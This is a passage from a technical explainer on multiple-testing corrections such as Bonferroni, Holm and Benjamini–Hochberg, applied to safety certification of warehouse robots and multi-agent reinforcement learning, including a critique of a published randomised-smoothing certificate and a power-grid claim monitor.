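When the correlation between tests is 0.5, Bonferroni's threshold is about four times too strict, but this adds only about 1,400 runs. At 0.9, it nearly doubles the number of runs. Tests at neighbouring timesteps can easily be this strongly correlated. *Analysing data from the psycholinguistic visual-world paradigm*, a comparison of methods for eye-tracking experiments, also criticises Bonferroni as too strict when researchers repeat a test in 100 adjacent time bins. One alternative it describes estimates the correlation between neighbouring tests and relaxes the threshold to match.

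Bonferroni is also hard to use when data are scarce. For tests of a failure rate, the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with m, because more clean runs quickly lower the p-value. For conformal prediction, it grows in proportion to m, because the radius has to be found among the errors in the calibration set, as with the 15,999 runs for 800 separate radii. A stricter threshold may be acceptable to engineers with a fast simulator but unusable for those with a few hundred recorded runs.

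### Resampling the largest result

When the tests are dependent, the engineers can sometimes let the data show how strict the threshold should be. Suppose they have new control software and want to know at which of the 800 agent-steps it changes a robot's distance from the nearest object. They could proceed as follows:

1. At each agent-step, calculate the difference in average distance between runs with the old and new software, divided by its standard error.
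2. Shuffle the labels "old" and "new" among the runs, keeping each run whole.
3. Recalculate all 800 differences and record the largest, ignoring signs.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times, and find the value that only 5% of the recorded maxima exceed.
5. Report a change wherever the real difference is above that value.

*PERMUTOOLS*, a software package for such tests, calls this "max correction". It controls the FWER because if any result exceeds a threshold, the largest one does too, so a threshold that the largest result exceeds 5% of the time gives a 5% chance of any false positive. *Temporally delayed linear modelling (TDLM) measures replay in both animals and humans* explains this for tests over a range of time lags.

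Each shuffle moves whole runs, so the 800 differences keep their dependence. If they nearly always rise and fall together, the largest is not much larger than a typical one, and the threshold is only a little stricter than for a single test. *Voxel-Based Dose–Toxicity Modeling for Predicting Post-Radiotherapy Toxicity* recommends the method for the same reason in medical imaging, where neighbouring points receive similar doses of radiation. The method also needs fewer shuffles than Bonferroni. The smallest possible p-value from N shuffles is about 1/(N + 1), so Bonferroni with 800 tests would need at least 15,999 shuffles, while 1,000 are plenty for the maximum.

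The engineers can combine this with Holm's idea. If the largest difference passes, they remove it and compare the next largest with the shuffled maxima of the remaining 799. Mathieu, Della Vecchia and colleagues (2023) do this in *AdaStop* to compare learning agents whose scores vary between training runs. They chose this procedure over Bonferroni because it accounts for dependence between comparisons. On a simulated hopping task, ten scores per agent were enough to separate one agent from two others, but 30 were not enough to separate it from a third. The error guarantee is exact for testing whether two agents have identical score distributions but approximate for testing whether their average scores differ, and the method can give wrong results with very few scores.

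*The sequential rejection principle of familywise error control* (2012) proves that Holm's procedure and these resampling methods are special cases of one general procedure, which rejects some hypotheses, updates the thresholds for the rest and repeats. This procedure controls the FWER if rejecting more hypotheses never makes the remaining thresholds stricter, and if each step would be valid on its own when every hypothesis rejected so far is false.

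Shuffling works for the software comparison because the labels are interchangeable if the old and new versions behave identically. The null hypothesis for a robot's certificate is that its violation probability is at least 0.001, and there are no labels to shuffle. Resampling the recorded runs doesn't help either if none of them contains a violation, because the new sets would have no violations from which to estimate how often they coincide. For certificates based on failures too rare to observe, the engineers still need Bonferroni's or Holm's thresholds, unless they replace the separate tests with one score per run.

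## Controlling the share of false certificates

Bonferroni's and Holm's thresholds are strict because they limit the chance of even one false certificate. Engineers who only need a list that is mostly right can control the FDR instead, which usually lets them certify more. The standard method is the *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure*, which Benjamini and Hochberg introduced together with the FDR. For m tests and a target of α, it has four steps:

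1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the p-value at each rank k with kα/m.
3. Find the largest rank at which the p-value is at or below its threshold.
4. Issue certificates for the test at that rank and for every test with a smaller p-value. If no rank qualifies, issue none.

Suppose a company has ten new robots and wants to pick some for a trial on a real floor. The table shows three methods applied to invented p-values at α = 0.05, with thresholds in brackets.

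| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni (0.005) | Holm | Benjamini–Hochberg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0004 | Pass | Pass (0.0050) | Pass (0.005) |
| 2 | 0.0021 | Pass | Pass (0.0056) | Pass (0.010) |
| 3 | 0.0058 | Fail | Pass (0.0063) | Pass (0.015) |
| 4 | 0.012 | Fail | Fail (0.0071) | Pass (0.020) |
| 5 | 0.027 | Fail | Fail | Pass (0.025) |
| 6 | 0.029 | Fail | Fail | Pass (0.030) |
| 7 | 0.041 | Fail | Fail | Fail (0.035) |
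| 8 | 0.13 | Fail | Fail | Fail (0.040) |
| 9 | 0.38 | Fail | Fail | Fail (0.045) |
| 10 | 0.74 | Fail | Fail | Fail (0.050) |

Bonferroni passes two robots, Holm three and Benjamini–Hochberg six. Under Benjamini–Hochberg, the fifth robot passes even though its p-value is above its own threshold, because the sixth robot's p-value meets its threshold. Holm's procedure stops at the fourth robot.

Benjamini and Hochberg tried their method on a trial of two clot-dissolving treatments in 421 heart attack patients. The medical researchers had compared 15 outcomes without correcting for multiple tests and concluded that one treatment reduced deaths in hospital (p = 0.0095). Bonferroni's threshold for 15 tests is 0.0033, which three results meet but mortality does not. Benjamini and Hochberg's method compares the mortality p-value, the fourth smallest, with 0.0133, so the reduction in deaths counts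 as significant. However, controlling the FDR doesn't limit the chance that this particular result is wrong.

### Why the average share stays below the target

If the engineers test m agent-steps at a common level a, they expect at most ma false certificates. With r certificates in total, a rough upper estimate of the false share is ma/r. Benjamini and Hochberg show that their procedure chooses the a that gives the most certificates while keeping this estimate at or below α. For the ten robots, a = 0.029 certifies six, and the estimate is 0.29/6, or 4.8%. Raising a to 0.041 would also certify the seventh robot, but the estimate would rise to 5.9%.

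This isn't yet a proof, because the engineers choose a after seeing the p-values. *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate* (Wang, 2022) gives a short proof for independent tests. Suppose robot 3 is unsafe at step 57 and its p-value is uniform, meaning that it falls at or below any level x with probability x. Let r be the number of certificates the procedure issues when we replace this p-value with zero. If the real p-value would have passed, the replacement doesn't change the number of certificates. The real p-value therefore passes exactly when it is at or below rα/m.

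Since r depends only on the other tests, the probability of passing, given r, is rα/m. When the test does pass, its false certificate makes up 1/r of the list. Its expected contribution to the false share is

(rα/m) × (1/r) = α/m,

whatever r is. Adding this up over the m₀ unsafe agent-steps gives

FDR = m₀α/m,

which is never more than α. With 40 unsafe agent-steps out of 800, the FDR is 0.25%. It is lower still if some of the 40 are well above the permitted violation probability, since those pass less often.

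The correction adds few runs when most tests give strong results. If all 800 agent-steps have clean records, the last threshold is 0.05, so 2,995 runs are enough to certify them all, whereas Bonferroni and Holm need 9,676. If only 700 have clean records, the threshold is 0.044 and the engineers need 3,128 runs. But each of the 40 unsafe agent-steps then has up to a 4.4% chance of passing. With independent tests, the chance that at least one passes is about 83%, so a low FDR can't support the claim that everything on the list is safe.

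The guarantee limits the average false share over repetitions of the whole procedure, including the test runs. Benjamini and Hochberg would have preferred to limit the false share in every batch, but no procedure that ever issues certificates can do this, because if all ten robots are unsafe, every certificate it issues is false.

### When the tests depend on each other

Wang's proof needs r to be independent of robot 3's p-value. *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing Under Dependency* (Benjamini and Yekutieli, 2001) shows that the same bound holds under a weaker condition, *positive regression dependence*. This condition concerns statements about the p-values that stay true if some of them rise, such as "no more than 50 are below 0.01". The probability of any such statement must never fall as the p-value of an unsafe agent-step rises.

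Under this condition, an unsafe agent-step that gets a low p-value by luck tends to get it when other p-values are also low. Its false certificate then makes up a small share of a long list of certificates. The average share of false certificates is higher when they appear mainly in short lists.

Benjamini and Yekutieli worked out how bad this can get. An unsafe agent-step's p-value has a probability of α/m of falling between the thresholds for ranks j − 1 and j. In the worst case, the list has only j certificates whenever this happens, so the false one makes up 1/j of it. Adding up over all ranks, the FDR can be as high as m₀α/m multiplied by

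1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/m.

The *Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure* first divides α by the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, which controls the FDR under any dependence. For m = 800 the sum is about 7.3, so the level drops from 0.05 to 0.0069. If all 800 agent-steps have clean records, certifying them takes 4,976 runs instead of 2,995.

That is still about half of what Bonferroni needs, but with fewer than eight certificates, the Benjamini–Yekutieli thresholds are stricter than Bonferroni's. For the ten robots, the sum is 2.93 and the procedure passes only two. Holm's procedure passes three, although it also allows any dependence between tests and controls a stricter error rate. Engineers with a small fleet therefore have little reason to use Benjamini–Yekutieli.

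### Which case robots on one floor fall under

For one-sided tests with normally distributed statistics, positive regression dependence holds if the statistic of each unsafe agent-step is not negatively correlated with any other. The statistics of safe agent-steps can be correlated with each other in any way. Positive regression dependence also holds if a single hidden factor pushes all the results in the same direction and they are otherwise independent.

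A crowded floor is roughly such a factor, since every robot has more violations in runs with many people. But robots also get in each other's way. At a narrow doorway, one robot may swerve towards the wall only when the other goes straight through, so each has violations in runs where the other has none. Their p-values would then be negatively related. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that with two negatively correlated tests the error rate can exceed α, though by very little at the usual levels, and they call the known worst case "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice".

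*The FDR-Linking Theorem* (2018) proves an upper bound on the FDR that depends only on how the p-values of the true null hypotheses are related. In certification, the true nulls are the unsafe agent-steps. An interaction at the doorway therefore matters most if both robots are unsafe there, which the engineers can't know in advance. If they can't rule out such interactions, they can use Benjamini–Yekutieli or the e-value version of Benjamini–Hochberg, neither of which requires an assumption about dependence.

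Benjamini–Hochberg can fail to control the FDR for two-sided tests, which look for a change in either direction, such as whether new control software alters a robot's distance from the nearest object. *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (Dobriban, 2026) gives a counterexample with correlated bell-curve statistics, in which the FDR is above 1.04% at a target of 1% once there are enough tests. The AI model GPT-5.6 Pro found the counterexample in about 90 minutes. For about twenty years, statisticians had widely believed that the procedure controls the FDR for two-sided tests with bell-curve statistics, however they are correlated.

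In this counterexample, 96% of the effects tested are absent, and a shared factor pushes their results and those of the real effects in opposite directions. Sun (2026), in *Why the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure tolerates correlated noise, and when it does not*, traced the excess to the 6% of cases in which the factor is unusually high. The absent effects then look large and the real ones small. The excess is tiny, but it rules out a general guarantee for two-sided tests.

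### Why false certificates come in bursts

A shared cause changes how errors are spread over batches, even where the FDR stays on target. Suppose half of the 800 agent-steps are exactly at the permitted limit and the other half are so safe that they always pass. With independent tests, the FDR is 2.5%, and a typical list has about 410 certificates, ten of them false. If the 400 unsafe agent-steps instead always share the same p-value, the FDR is still 2.5%, but all the errors fall in 5% of batches. In those batches all 400 pass and half of the certificates are false, while in the other 95% none of them passes and the list has no false certificates.

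Sun measured a milder version of this in 1,000 data sets built from real measurements of gene activity, with artificial effects added to about a tenth of 10,000 genes. The false share averaged 8.0%, below the 10% target, but its standard deviation was 12.8 percentage points. It averaged 1.5% in the best fifth of the data sets and 27.1% in the worst fifth.

The average share of false discoveries is stable because a shared cause that produces more false discoveries also produces more discoveries overall. This loosens the threshold, and false discoveries are less inflated at a looser threshold. Sun calculates that with a typical correlation of 0.1, the average moves by about 1% of its value, while the standard deviation of the share grows to about 60% of the average. Sun also gives a method for estimating the false share in a single data set from the overall spread of its results. In a leukaemia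 study with 1,579 discoveries at a 10% target, the estimate was 54%. The method was designed for thousands of tests with measurable effects, so it would be of little use for robots with hardly any violations.

A monitor's p-values also depend on each other because they share a calibration set, but Hennhöfer and colleagues explain that Benjamini–Hochberg allows this kind of dependence. Their software can guard against an unlucky calibration set by adjusting the p-values to be valid for that particular set with, for example, 90% confidence, but the monitor then misses more anomalies. The usual proof for Benjamini–Hochberg fails if the software weights the normal readings to match changed conditions, such as a busier season, because the p-values may no longer be positively regression dependent.

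### Giving some tests more weight

The engineers may expect some agent-steps to be safer than others, for instance those in open aisles. Genovese, Roeder and Wasserman (2006), in *False discovery control with p-value weighting*, show how to use such expectations:

1. Give each test a positive weight, so that the weights average one.
2. Divide each p-value by its weight.
3. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the results.

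A larger weight makes a certificate easier to get. In the proof, an unsafe agent-step with weight w contributes αw/m to the FDR instead of α/m. The FDR is therefore α/m times the total weight of the unsafe agent-steps. If all the weights add up to m, this is at most α. Weights based on good guesses increase power, and Genovese and colleagues find that bad guesses reduce it only slightly unless the weights are very large. In the warehouse, halving a test's weight adds only about 693 clean runs. *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) reports that the guarantee also holds under positive regression dependence.

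Suppose the engineers give a weight of 3 to 200 agent-steps in open aisles and leave the other 600 at 1. The average weight is then 1.5, so the FDR can be as high as 7.5%. It reaches that level if all 800 agent-steps are exactly at the limit and the tests are independent. Dividing every weight by 1.5 restores the 5% guarantee. If only 40 agent-steps were unsafe, the FDR would be at most 0.75% even without this correction, but the engineers have no way of knowing how many are unsafe.

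As with unequal shares of an error budget, choosing weights after seeing the p-values is much worse. Suppose all ten new robots are exactly at the permitted limit, and the engineers give a weight of 10 to the one with the smallest p-value and almost nothing to the rest. The weights still average one, but the favoured robot passes if its p-value is at most 0.05, so with independent tests the FDR is 40% instead of 5%. With 800 tests it would be practically 100%. Even giving a weight of nearly 2 to the smaller half of 800 p-values and nearly 0 to the rest would roughly double the FDR to 10%.

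The engineers can base weights on last year's runs, as long as this year's p-values come from new runs. Weights can also reflect how much each agent matters to the team, as in the certificate by Mu and colleagues.

### Which tests to pool

A pooled list of certificates can have a low FDR even when every certificate for one agent is false. If a company certifies 20 robots at 200 steps each and one robot is unsafe throughout, only 5% of the 4,000 certificates are false, but these include all 200 for that robot.

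The engineers can apply the procedure to all 800 tests in one batch, to a batch of four robots at each step, or to a batch of 200 steps for each robot. Suppose robot 3 is exactly at the permitted limit at every step, the other three robots are clearly safe, and the tests are independent. All three choices keep the FDR within 5% for each batch, but they give very different results for robot 3.

| Tests in one batch | Steps at which robot 3 is certified, on average | Chance that robot 3 gets no certificate |
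|---|---|---|
| All 800 | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| Four robots at one step | 10 | 0.004% |
| One robot's 200 steps | 0.06 | 95% |

In the first two cases, the other robots' good records loosen robot 3's threshold. Pooling all 800 tests raises it to about 0.038, and pooling by step raises it to 0.05, the same as with no correction. When robot 3 is tested on its own, its threshold depends only on its own record.

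In a large fleet, testing each robot separately may not control the share of false certificates on the combined list. Benjamini and Yekutieli note that separate control usually carries over to the combined list if the groups are large and none consists only of true null hypotheses, but robot 3's group does consist only of these. If 100 robots were all like robot 3, about five would get false certificates. The combined list would contain at least one certificate 99.4% of the time, and every certificate on it would be false. The engineers could prevent this by dividing the 5% among the robots, as Bonferroni does.

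When real effects are spread over several groups, pooling the groups or testing them separately may make little difference under FDR control. Benjamini and Yekutieli reanalysed a study of children exposed to low levels of lead, which had 35 outcomes in three groups: teachers' ratings, intelligence scores, and tests of language and reaction time. Controlling the FDR at 5% gave the same nine significant results whether they pooled the groups or not. FWER control gave six significant results when they tested the groups separately and two when they pooled them.

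### A monitor that pools claims at each step

*GridAnchor* (Bahi and Masrur, 2026) describes a monitor for three agents that run a simulated rural power grid. One agent forecasts demand and renewable output, another estimates voltages, and the third, a small language model, controls energy storage and decides when to cut generation. They make about 300 numerical claims every 15 minutes. The monitor scores each claim, gets a p-value by comparing the score with those of correct claims from other days, and applies Benjamini–Hochberg to all the claims at that step with a target false discovery rate of 10%. The null hypothesis is that a claim is correct, so false positives are false alarms.

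The proof of FDR control assumes that the claims are independent once the calibration data are fixed. Bahi and Masrur call this "an idealization", since all the claims describe the same grid. They checked the FDR in simulations with inserted errors. The FDR was 10.7% at steps without an inserted error, 46.8% at steps with one, and 18.1% overall. At steps where the monitor flagged anything, an average of 85% of the flags were false. The overall FDR is much lower because most steps had no flags and counted as zero.

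Even the 10.7% FDR means frequent false alarms. When every claim is correct, any flag is false, so the FDR is the chance of raising at least one flag at a given step. With 96 steps a day, about ten steps would have false alarms on a day without errors. When the monitor tested each claim separately at 10%, without the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the FDR was 98.4%.

The FDR is high during errors because the monitor checks claims against each other using the physics of the grid, so one wrong claim makes correct claims look suspicious. In tests at a 5% level, it flagged 5.1% of correct claims at steps without an inserted error but 16.7% of correct claims at steps with a wrong claim. The p-values for correct claims at those steps were too low, and no correction for dependence, including Benjamini and Yekutieli's, can repair that. A warehouse monitor calibrated only on normal runs could have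 the same problem once one robot misbehaves and the others react to it.

When Bahi and Masrur used one calibration set for all six types of claim, the false alarm rate was 5.0% overall but ranged from 0.6% to 26.0% across types. With a separate set for each type, the rate ranged from 4.8% to 7.7%.

False flags did little harm in this system because the monitor responds to a flag only by replacing a suspect value, querying an agent again or adjusting the agent's action. Over 16 simulated test days, the monitor kept every voltage within its limits while cutting 8.9% more generation than a controller with access to the true state of the grid.

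### Lists for further inspection

The FDR is most useful for a list that someone will check. Benjamini and Hochberg give the example of screening chemicals for drug development, where too many false leads would waste effort in the next round of tests. Because that round will catch most mistakes, Benjamini and Yekutieli suggest the FDR target can be higher than the usual 5%.

After a software change, the warehouse engineers could use a 20% target to decide which of the 800 agent-steps to review on video. On average over many such reviews, at most 20% of the flagged agent-steps would be unaffected by the change. The target doesn't limit how many real changes the engineers miss, so the review can't replace a safety test.

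The company could also screen a large fleet for robots worth testing further. Each robot that passes the screen would need a test on fresh runs before it worked near people, because the company selected it for its good results in the first set. If the company then wants to buy just one of the robots that pass, it should control the FWER in the final test. Benjamini and Hochberg say the same of medical trials that compare several new treatments with a standard one so that doctors can choose a single treatment.

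## A published certificate for cooperative agents, examined

Mu and colleagues, who raised the N × T problem for cooperative agents, also proposed a solution. They weight each agent's p-value by the agent's importance to the team and then apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. They present this as the first robustness certificate for cooperative agents trained by reinforcement learning. The certificate guarantees that small disturbances to what the agents observe won't change their actions, but not that those actions were safe to begin with.

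### From votes to a certified radius

The method builds on *randomised smoothing*, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed for image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. For robot 3 at step 57, it works like this:

1. Add random noise to every number in the robot's camera image, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Record the action that the policy chooses.
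3. Repeat this 10,000 times, counting each action as a vote.
4. Take the action with the most votes and test whether its true share of the vote is at least one half.
5. Calculate a lower confidence bound p on that share. The certified radius is σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard bell curve stays below with probability p.

The certificate covers the policy that decides by vote, so the robot has to vote in this way when it works, too.

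A disturbance shifts the centre of the noise. Cohen and colleagues asked which policy would lose the most votes from such a shift. The answer is a policy that brakes on one side of a flat boundary, at right angles to the disturbance, and does something else on the other side. Even then, a disturbance of size d reduces braking's share only from p to

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard bell curve is below z. Braking keeps its majority as long as d is less than σΦ⁻¹(p). (The size d is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the image.) If robot 3 brakes in 9,000 of the 10,000 samples, the 95% lower bound on its share is about 0.895 and the radius is 1.25σ. A disturbance of size σ would still leave braking with 60% of the vote. The proof assumes nothing about the policy, which can be a neural network of any size.

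If no action has a majority, the engineers can sometimes still certify a radius by using the runner-up's share as well:

(σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower bound on the top action's share and p₂ an upper bound on the runner-up's. They don't know in advance which action will be the runner-up, so they need bounds that hold for every action at once. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, show that splitting the error level between two bounds isn't enough, a mistake they found in earlier papers. With five possible actions, each bound needs a fifth of the error level.

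For the simpler formula, Cohen and colleagues pick the top action from one set of samples and estimate its share from another. Mu and colleagues use the same samples for both steps. With this reuse, if two actions are equally likely, either could come out ahead by chance, so the probability of wrongly finding a majority is almost double the error level.

### Votes in a team

Mu and colleagues first counted votes for whole combinations of actions, but this works badly for teams. If each of four robots independently chooses its usual action in 80% of samples, the usual combination gets only 41% of the vote. They therefore count each robot's votes separately. With an 80% share, each robot has a radius of about 0.84σ, before any allowance for sampling error. One set of 10,000 samples is enough for the whole team, because each sample adds noise to every robot's observation.

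Counting votes also has an advantage over *CROP* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021), an earlier method for single agents that averages the agent's estimated value of each action over the noise. *CROP* calculates the radius from the two highest averages, relative to the range of possible values. If values run from 0 to 100 and the top two actions average 52 and 50, the radius is only 0.025σ, even if the same action has the higher value in every sample. *CROP* also has to estimate the range from a finite set of states, whereas a share of votes always lies between 0 and 1. In the Atari game Freeway, Mu and colleagues certified higher rewards than *CROP* did. That comparison used 200 timesteps and an error level of 0.05 for each test, with no correction for the number of steps.

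### The importance factor

A team's smallest radius can be zero because of one robot whose choice makes no difference, such as a parked robot that might turn its camera left or right. To ignore changes in such choices, Mu and colleagues calculate an *importance factor* for each agent at each step. This is the estimated value to the team of the agents' current actions, minus the average value if this agent's action varies as it does under noise.

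Suppose braking is worth 10 to the team and turning left is worth 4, and robot 3 brakes in 70% of noisy samples. The average is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2, so the factor is 1.8. The full procedure at each step is then:

1. Calculate a p-value for each agent, with the null hypothesis that its top action has less than half the vote.
2. Multiply the p-value by the agent's importance factor.
3. Apply Benjamini–Hochberg to the products.
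4. Drop the agents that fail.
5. Report the smallest radius among the rest, along with a list of those agents.

This gives a radius for each step but no limit on how much reward the team could lose. To find that limit, Mu and colleagues search a tree of possible runs. Wherever an agent's weighted p-value is above the error level, they simulate what follows from both the agent's top action and its second choice. The certified reward is the lowest total reward over all the branches, and the certified radius is the smallest radius found during the search.

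### What the experiments found

The team experiments used 10,000 samples for each vote and an error level of 0.01. In Checkers, one agent earns the team ten times as many points per apple as the other, so it should collect all the apples while the other eats the lemons in the way. In Switch, four agents have to pass through a narrow corridor one at a time, and each earns five points for reaching home. Mu and colleagues trained the teams with two standard methods, VDN and QMIX. VDN adds up the agents' separate values, while QMIX combines them with a neural network. They also attacked each team with PGD, which uses the network's gradients to search for damaging disturbances.

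| Game and training | Radius at σ = 0.03, 0.06, 0.1 | Certified reward | Reward under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers, VDN | 0.0117, 0.0221, 0.0309 | 79.84 at all three | 79.84 at all three |
| Checkers, QMIX | 0.0144, 0.0369, 0.0384 | 19.96 at all three | 19.96 at all three |
| Switch, VDN | 0.0147, 0.284, 0.036 | 19.4, 14.4, 14 | 19.4, 19.4, 14.4 |
| Switch, QMIX | 0.0173, 0.0233, 0.038 | −20 at all three | −20 at all three |

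The 0.284 for Switch is almost certainly a misprint for 0.0284. Even if all 10,000 samples agreed, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.06 would be about 0.199. A radius of 0.284 would require around 4.2 million samples, all in agreement. Mu's (2023) thesis, *Assessment of the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks (DNNs)*, describes the method again and gives the same figure.

The other radii are small. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.036 allows one pixel value to change by about 9 levels out of 255. Mu and colleagues conclude that QMIX teams are more robust than VDN teams. However, the QMIX team in Switch scored −20 with or without an attack, so its larger radius at two of the three noise levels has little practical use.

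No attack pushed the reward below the certified value. This is encouraging but doesn't prove the lower bound, because an attack can only disprove one. PGD chooses its disturbances one step at a time. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) also describes attackers that learn to do as much damage as possible over a whole run, which would be a harder test.

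Mu's thesis adds a traffic game with four or ten cars. With ten cars trained by QMIX at σ = 0.1, the certified reward was −175.45, while the attack reduced the reward only to −79. To save time, the search abandons a branch once its total exceeds the lowest final total found so far, which is valid only if later rewards can't be negative. Rewards in the traffic game are negative, so this shortcut could have missed lower totals if it was used there. The thesis says that the search ran without it for QMIX in Switch but doesn't say so for the traffic game.

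### Does the correction control the error?

The proofs in Mu's thesis derive the radius for agents whose top action has a majority, but they don't cover the importance factor or the Benjamini–Hochberg step. The problems below, which neither the paper nor the thesis discusses, follow from the algorithms as printed. The released code may differ.

Mu and colleagues calculate that if they report the smallest radius of N agents, the probability of an error can rise to Nα. In fact, the smallest radius needs no correction, for the same reason as the joint certificate: it can be too large only if the least robust agent's own radius is too large. (This assumes that separate samples choose the action to test.)

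Dropping agents brings back the need for a correction. Suppose all four warehouse robots are exactly at 50% and the error level is 0.05. If the engineers may drop the robots that fail, they can report a positive radius whenever at least one robot passes by chance, which happens 18.5% of the time. Benjamini–Hochberg reduces this to 5% at each step, but over 200 steps an average of ten will still have a false certificate. Mu and colleagues identify N × T tests but correct for only N at a time. The simpler correction they suggest, an error level of α/N, also doesn't account for the number of steps.

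The correction also covers only whether an agent's top action has a majority. An agent with a clear majority can still get a radius that is too large, because its lower confidence bound has its own chance of being wrong. The tree search calculates this bound at the uncorrected level.

### Problems with the importance factor

The factor seems to work in the wrong direction when it is used to choose which agents to drop. A large factor raises an agent's p-value, so an important agent with weak evidence fails the test and no longer affects the smallest radius, while an unimportant agent with the same evidence passes and still affects it. Yet Mu and colleagues write that their method ignores the radii of low-impact agents in Switch.

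The factor rarely matters when an agent has a majority. With 5,300 votes out of 10,000, the p-value is about one in a billion, so the agent would pass even with a factor of 1,000. The factor matters mainly when it is close to zero or negative, because then an agent can pass without a majority. If all four robots lack a majority and their factors are below the error level, all four pass every time and the false discovery rate is 100%.

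Changing the units of reward can have the same effect. If the engineers count reward in thousands of points instead of single points, every factor becomes 1,000 times smaller and more agents pass, even though the robots haven't changed.

An agent with a factor of zero can still do harm. Suppose robot 3 brakes in 40% of samples, turns left in 30% and turns right in 30%, and these actions are worth 10, 20 and 0 to the team. The average is 10, the same as for braking, so the factor is zero. But someone who disturbs the camera on purpose would aim for the right turn. To account for this, the factor would have to use the worst alternative instead of the average.

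The values themselves may also be poor. Mu and colleagues count votes because cooperative agents train on the assumption that everyone picks the best action, so their value estimates are unreliable when some agents behave badly. The importance factor relies on the same estimates in that situation. It also uses vote shares from the samples that produced the p-values, although weights must not depend on the results they weight.

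### Problems with the tree search

In the tree search, the factor has the right effect, since the search tries an agent's second choice when the agent is important and its evidence is weak. But the search compares each weighted p-value with the full error level instead of using Benjamini–Hochberg, so the certified rewards in the table aren't corrected for multiple tests. Switch can last 100 steps, which means 400 tests along a single branch, and every extra branch adds more.

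Trying only the top two actions can also miss a third action that wins. Where the evidence is weak, Mu and colleagues calculate the radius within which the top two actions together keep more than half the vote. But agents in Checkers and Switch have five actions, so a disturbance could leave the top two with 25.5% each and a third with 49%, which would win. To rule this out, the top two need at least two thirds of the vote between them. If the lower bound on their joint share is 0.9, this requirement reduces the radius from 1.28σ to 0.85σ. Apart from the misprint, the published radii correspond to vote shares of 62% to 73%, and any that came from such a step are too large.

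The printed algorithm also adds an action's estimated value to the running total, although that value already includes future rewards. This is probably a notation error. The 19.4 points reported for Switch are close to the 20 that four agents earn by reaching home, so the experiments most likely added up actual rewards.

### A repaired version

The engineers could keep the separate votes and the idea of importance while giving all 800 agent-steps a shared error budget of 0.05:

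1. In a set of pilot runs, estimate how much the team would lose at each agent-step if the robot took its worst alternative action. Set a small positive minimum for this loss.
2. Give each agent-step a share of the 0.05 in inverse proportion to its loss, so that important agent-steps get stricter tests. Fix these shares before certification begins.
3. At each step of the certification run, use 1,000 samples to choose every robot's action.
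4. Draw 10,000 fresh samples and calculate a lower bound on each action's share, using that agent-step's error level.
5. Calculate the radius from this bound, or set it to zero if the bound is one half or less. Publish all 800 radii.

By the union bound, all 800 radii are simultaneously correct with probability at least 0.95. The engineers can therefore choose which robots to leave out after seeing the results and report the smallest remaining radius. Changing the units of reward has no effect, because only the relative losses matter. A poor estimate of importance gives some agent-steps a less suitable share of the allowed error but doesn't affect the guarantee.

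The shares have little effect on the radii. Suppose a change of action would hurt the team ten times as much at 80 of the agent-steps as at the other 720. The error level is then about 0.0000069 for each of the 80 and 0.000069 for each of the others. A robot that chooses the same action in 7,000 of 10,000 samples gets a radius of 0.467σ at the stricter level and 0.474σ at the looser one, compared with 0.503σ without any correction. Equal shares would do nearly as well and make the pilot runs unnecessary.

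To certify the team's reward, the engineers would fix the radius in advance and have the search try every action that could win the vote within that radius. The single-agent version of the search in Mu's thesis has a formula for finding these actions, which compares the top action with each alternative in turn. The search needs no importance factor, because the simulated reward shows whether a robot's change of action is harmless.

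The engineers can't know beforehand how many states the search will visit, so they would set a maximum and divide the error budget by the number of tests this allows. If the search reaches the maximum, they would issue no certificate. The division is valid even though earlier results determine which states come next, because each state gets fresh samples. It would shrink the published radius of 0.036 for Switch only slightly, to about 0.034 with 400 tests and 0.032 with a million.

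A robot whose vote is nearly tied is a bigger obstacle, since it gets almost no radius with or without a correction. Better training may help. *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025) describes a way to train single agents to have larger certified radii as well as high rewards, though only for agents that choose from a fixed list of actions.

### Certifying the reward of whole runs

*ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) avoids tests at each step by giving each noisy run one score, its total reward. It uses one set of runs to choose the settings of a formula for the lowest average reward under attack, then calculates the certified bound from fresh runs. This requires only one confidence bound, however many steps a run has. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) extends reward certificates to exponential utility, which can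 give bad runs more weight than a plain average does.

ReCePS limits the total disturbance over the whole run, so its limit isn't directly comparable with a per-step radius. If an attacker spreads the disturbance evenly over 200 steps, each step gets only about 7% of the total size. The method is for single agents. The warehouse engineers could treat their four robots as one large agent, but the certificate wouldn't show which robot is easiest to disturb.

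## Testing one agent at every step without inflating the error

Engineers know a run's total reward only when the run is over. To certify a robot or raise an alarm while it is still working, they have to check the evidence as it arrives, and an ordinary test doesn't account for these repeated checks.

Suppose the engineers plan to certify robot 3 at step 57 after 2,995 clean runs. If a violation occurs, they continue testing and accept one violation in about 4,740 runs, two in about 6,300 or three in about 7,750. Each rule is a valid 5% test on its own. But a robot whose violation rate is exactly at the permitted limit satisfies at least one of the four rules nearly 11% of the time, and that probability keeps rising as long as the engineers keep extending the test in this way.

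### Repeated looks at growing data

Medical statisticians calculated the size of this effect decades ago. The table gives figures from *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* (Pocock, 1978) for a trial of two equally good treatments. The investigators test for a difference after each equal-sized batch of patients and stop at the first significant result.

| Looks at the data | Chance of a false positive, testing at 5% each time | Level per look that keeps the total at 5% |
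|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 8% | 2.94% |
| 5 | 14% | 1.58% |
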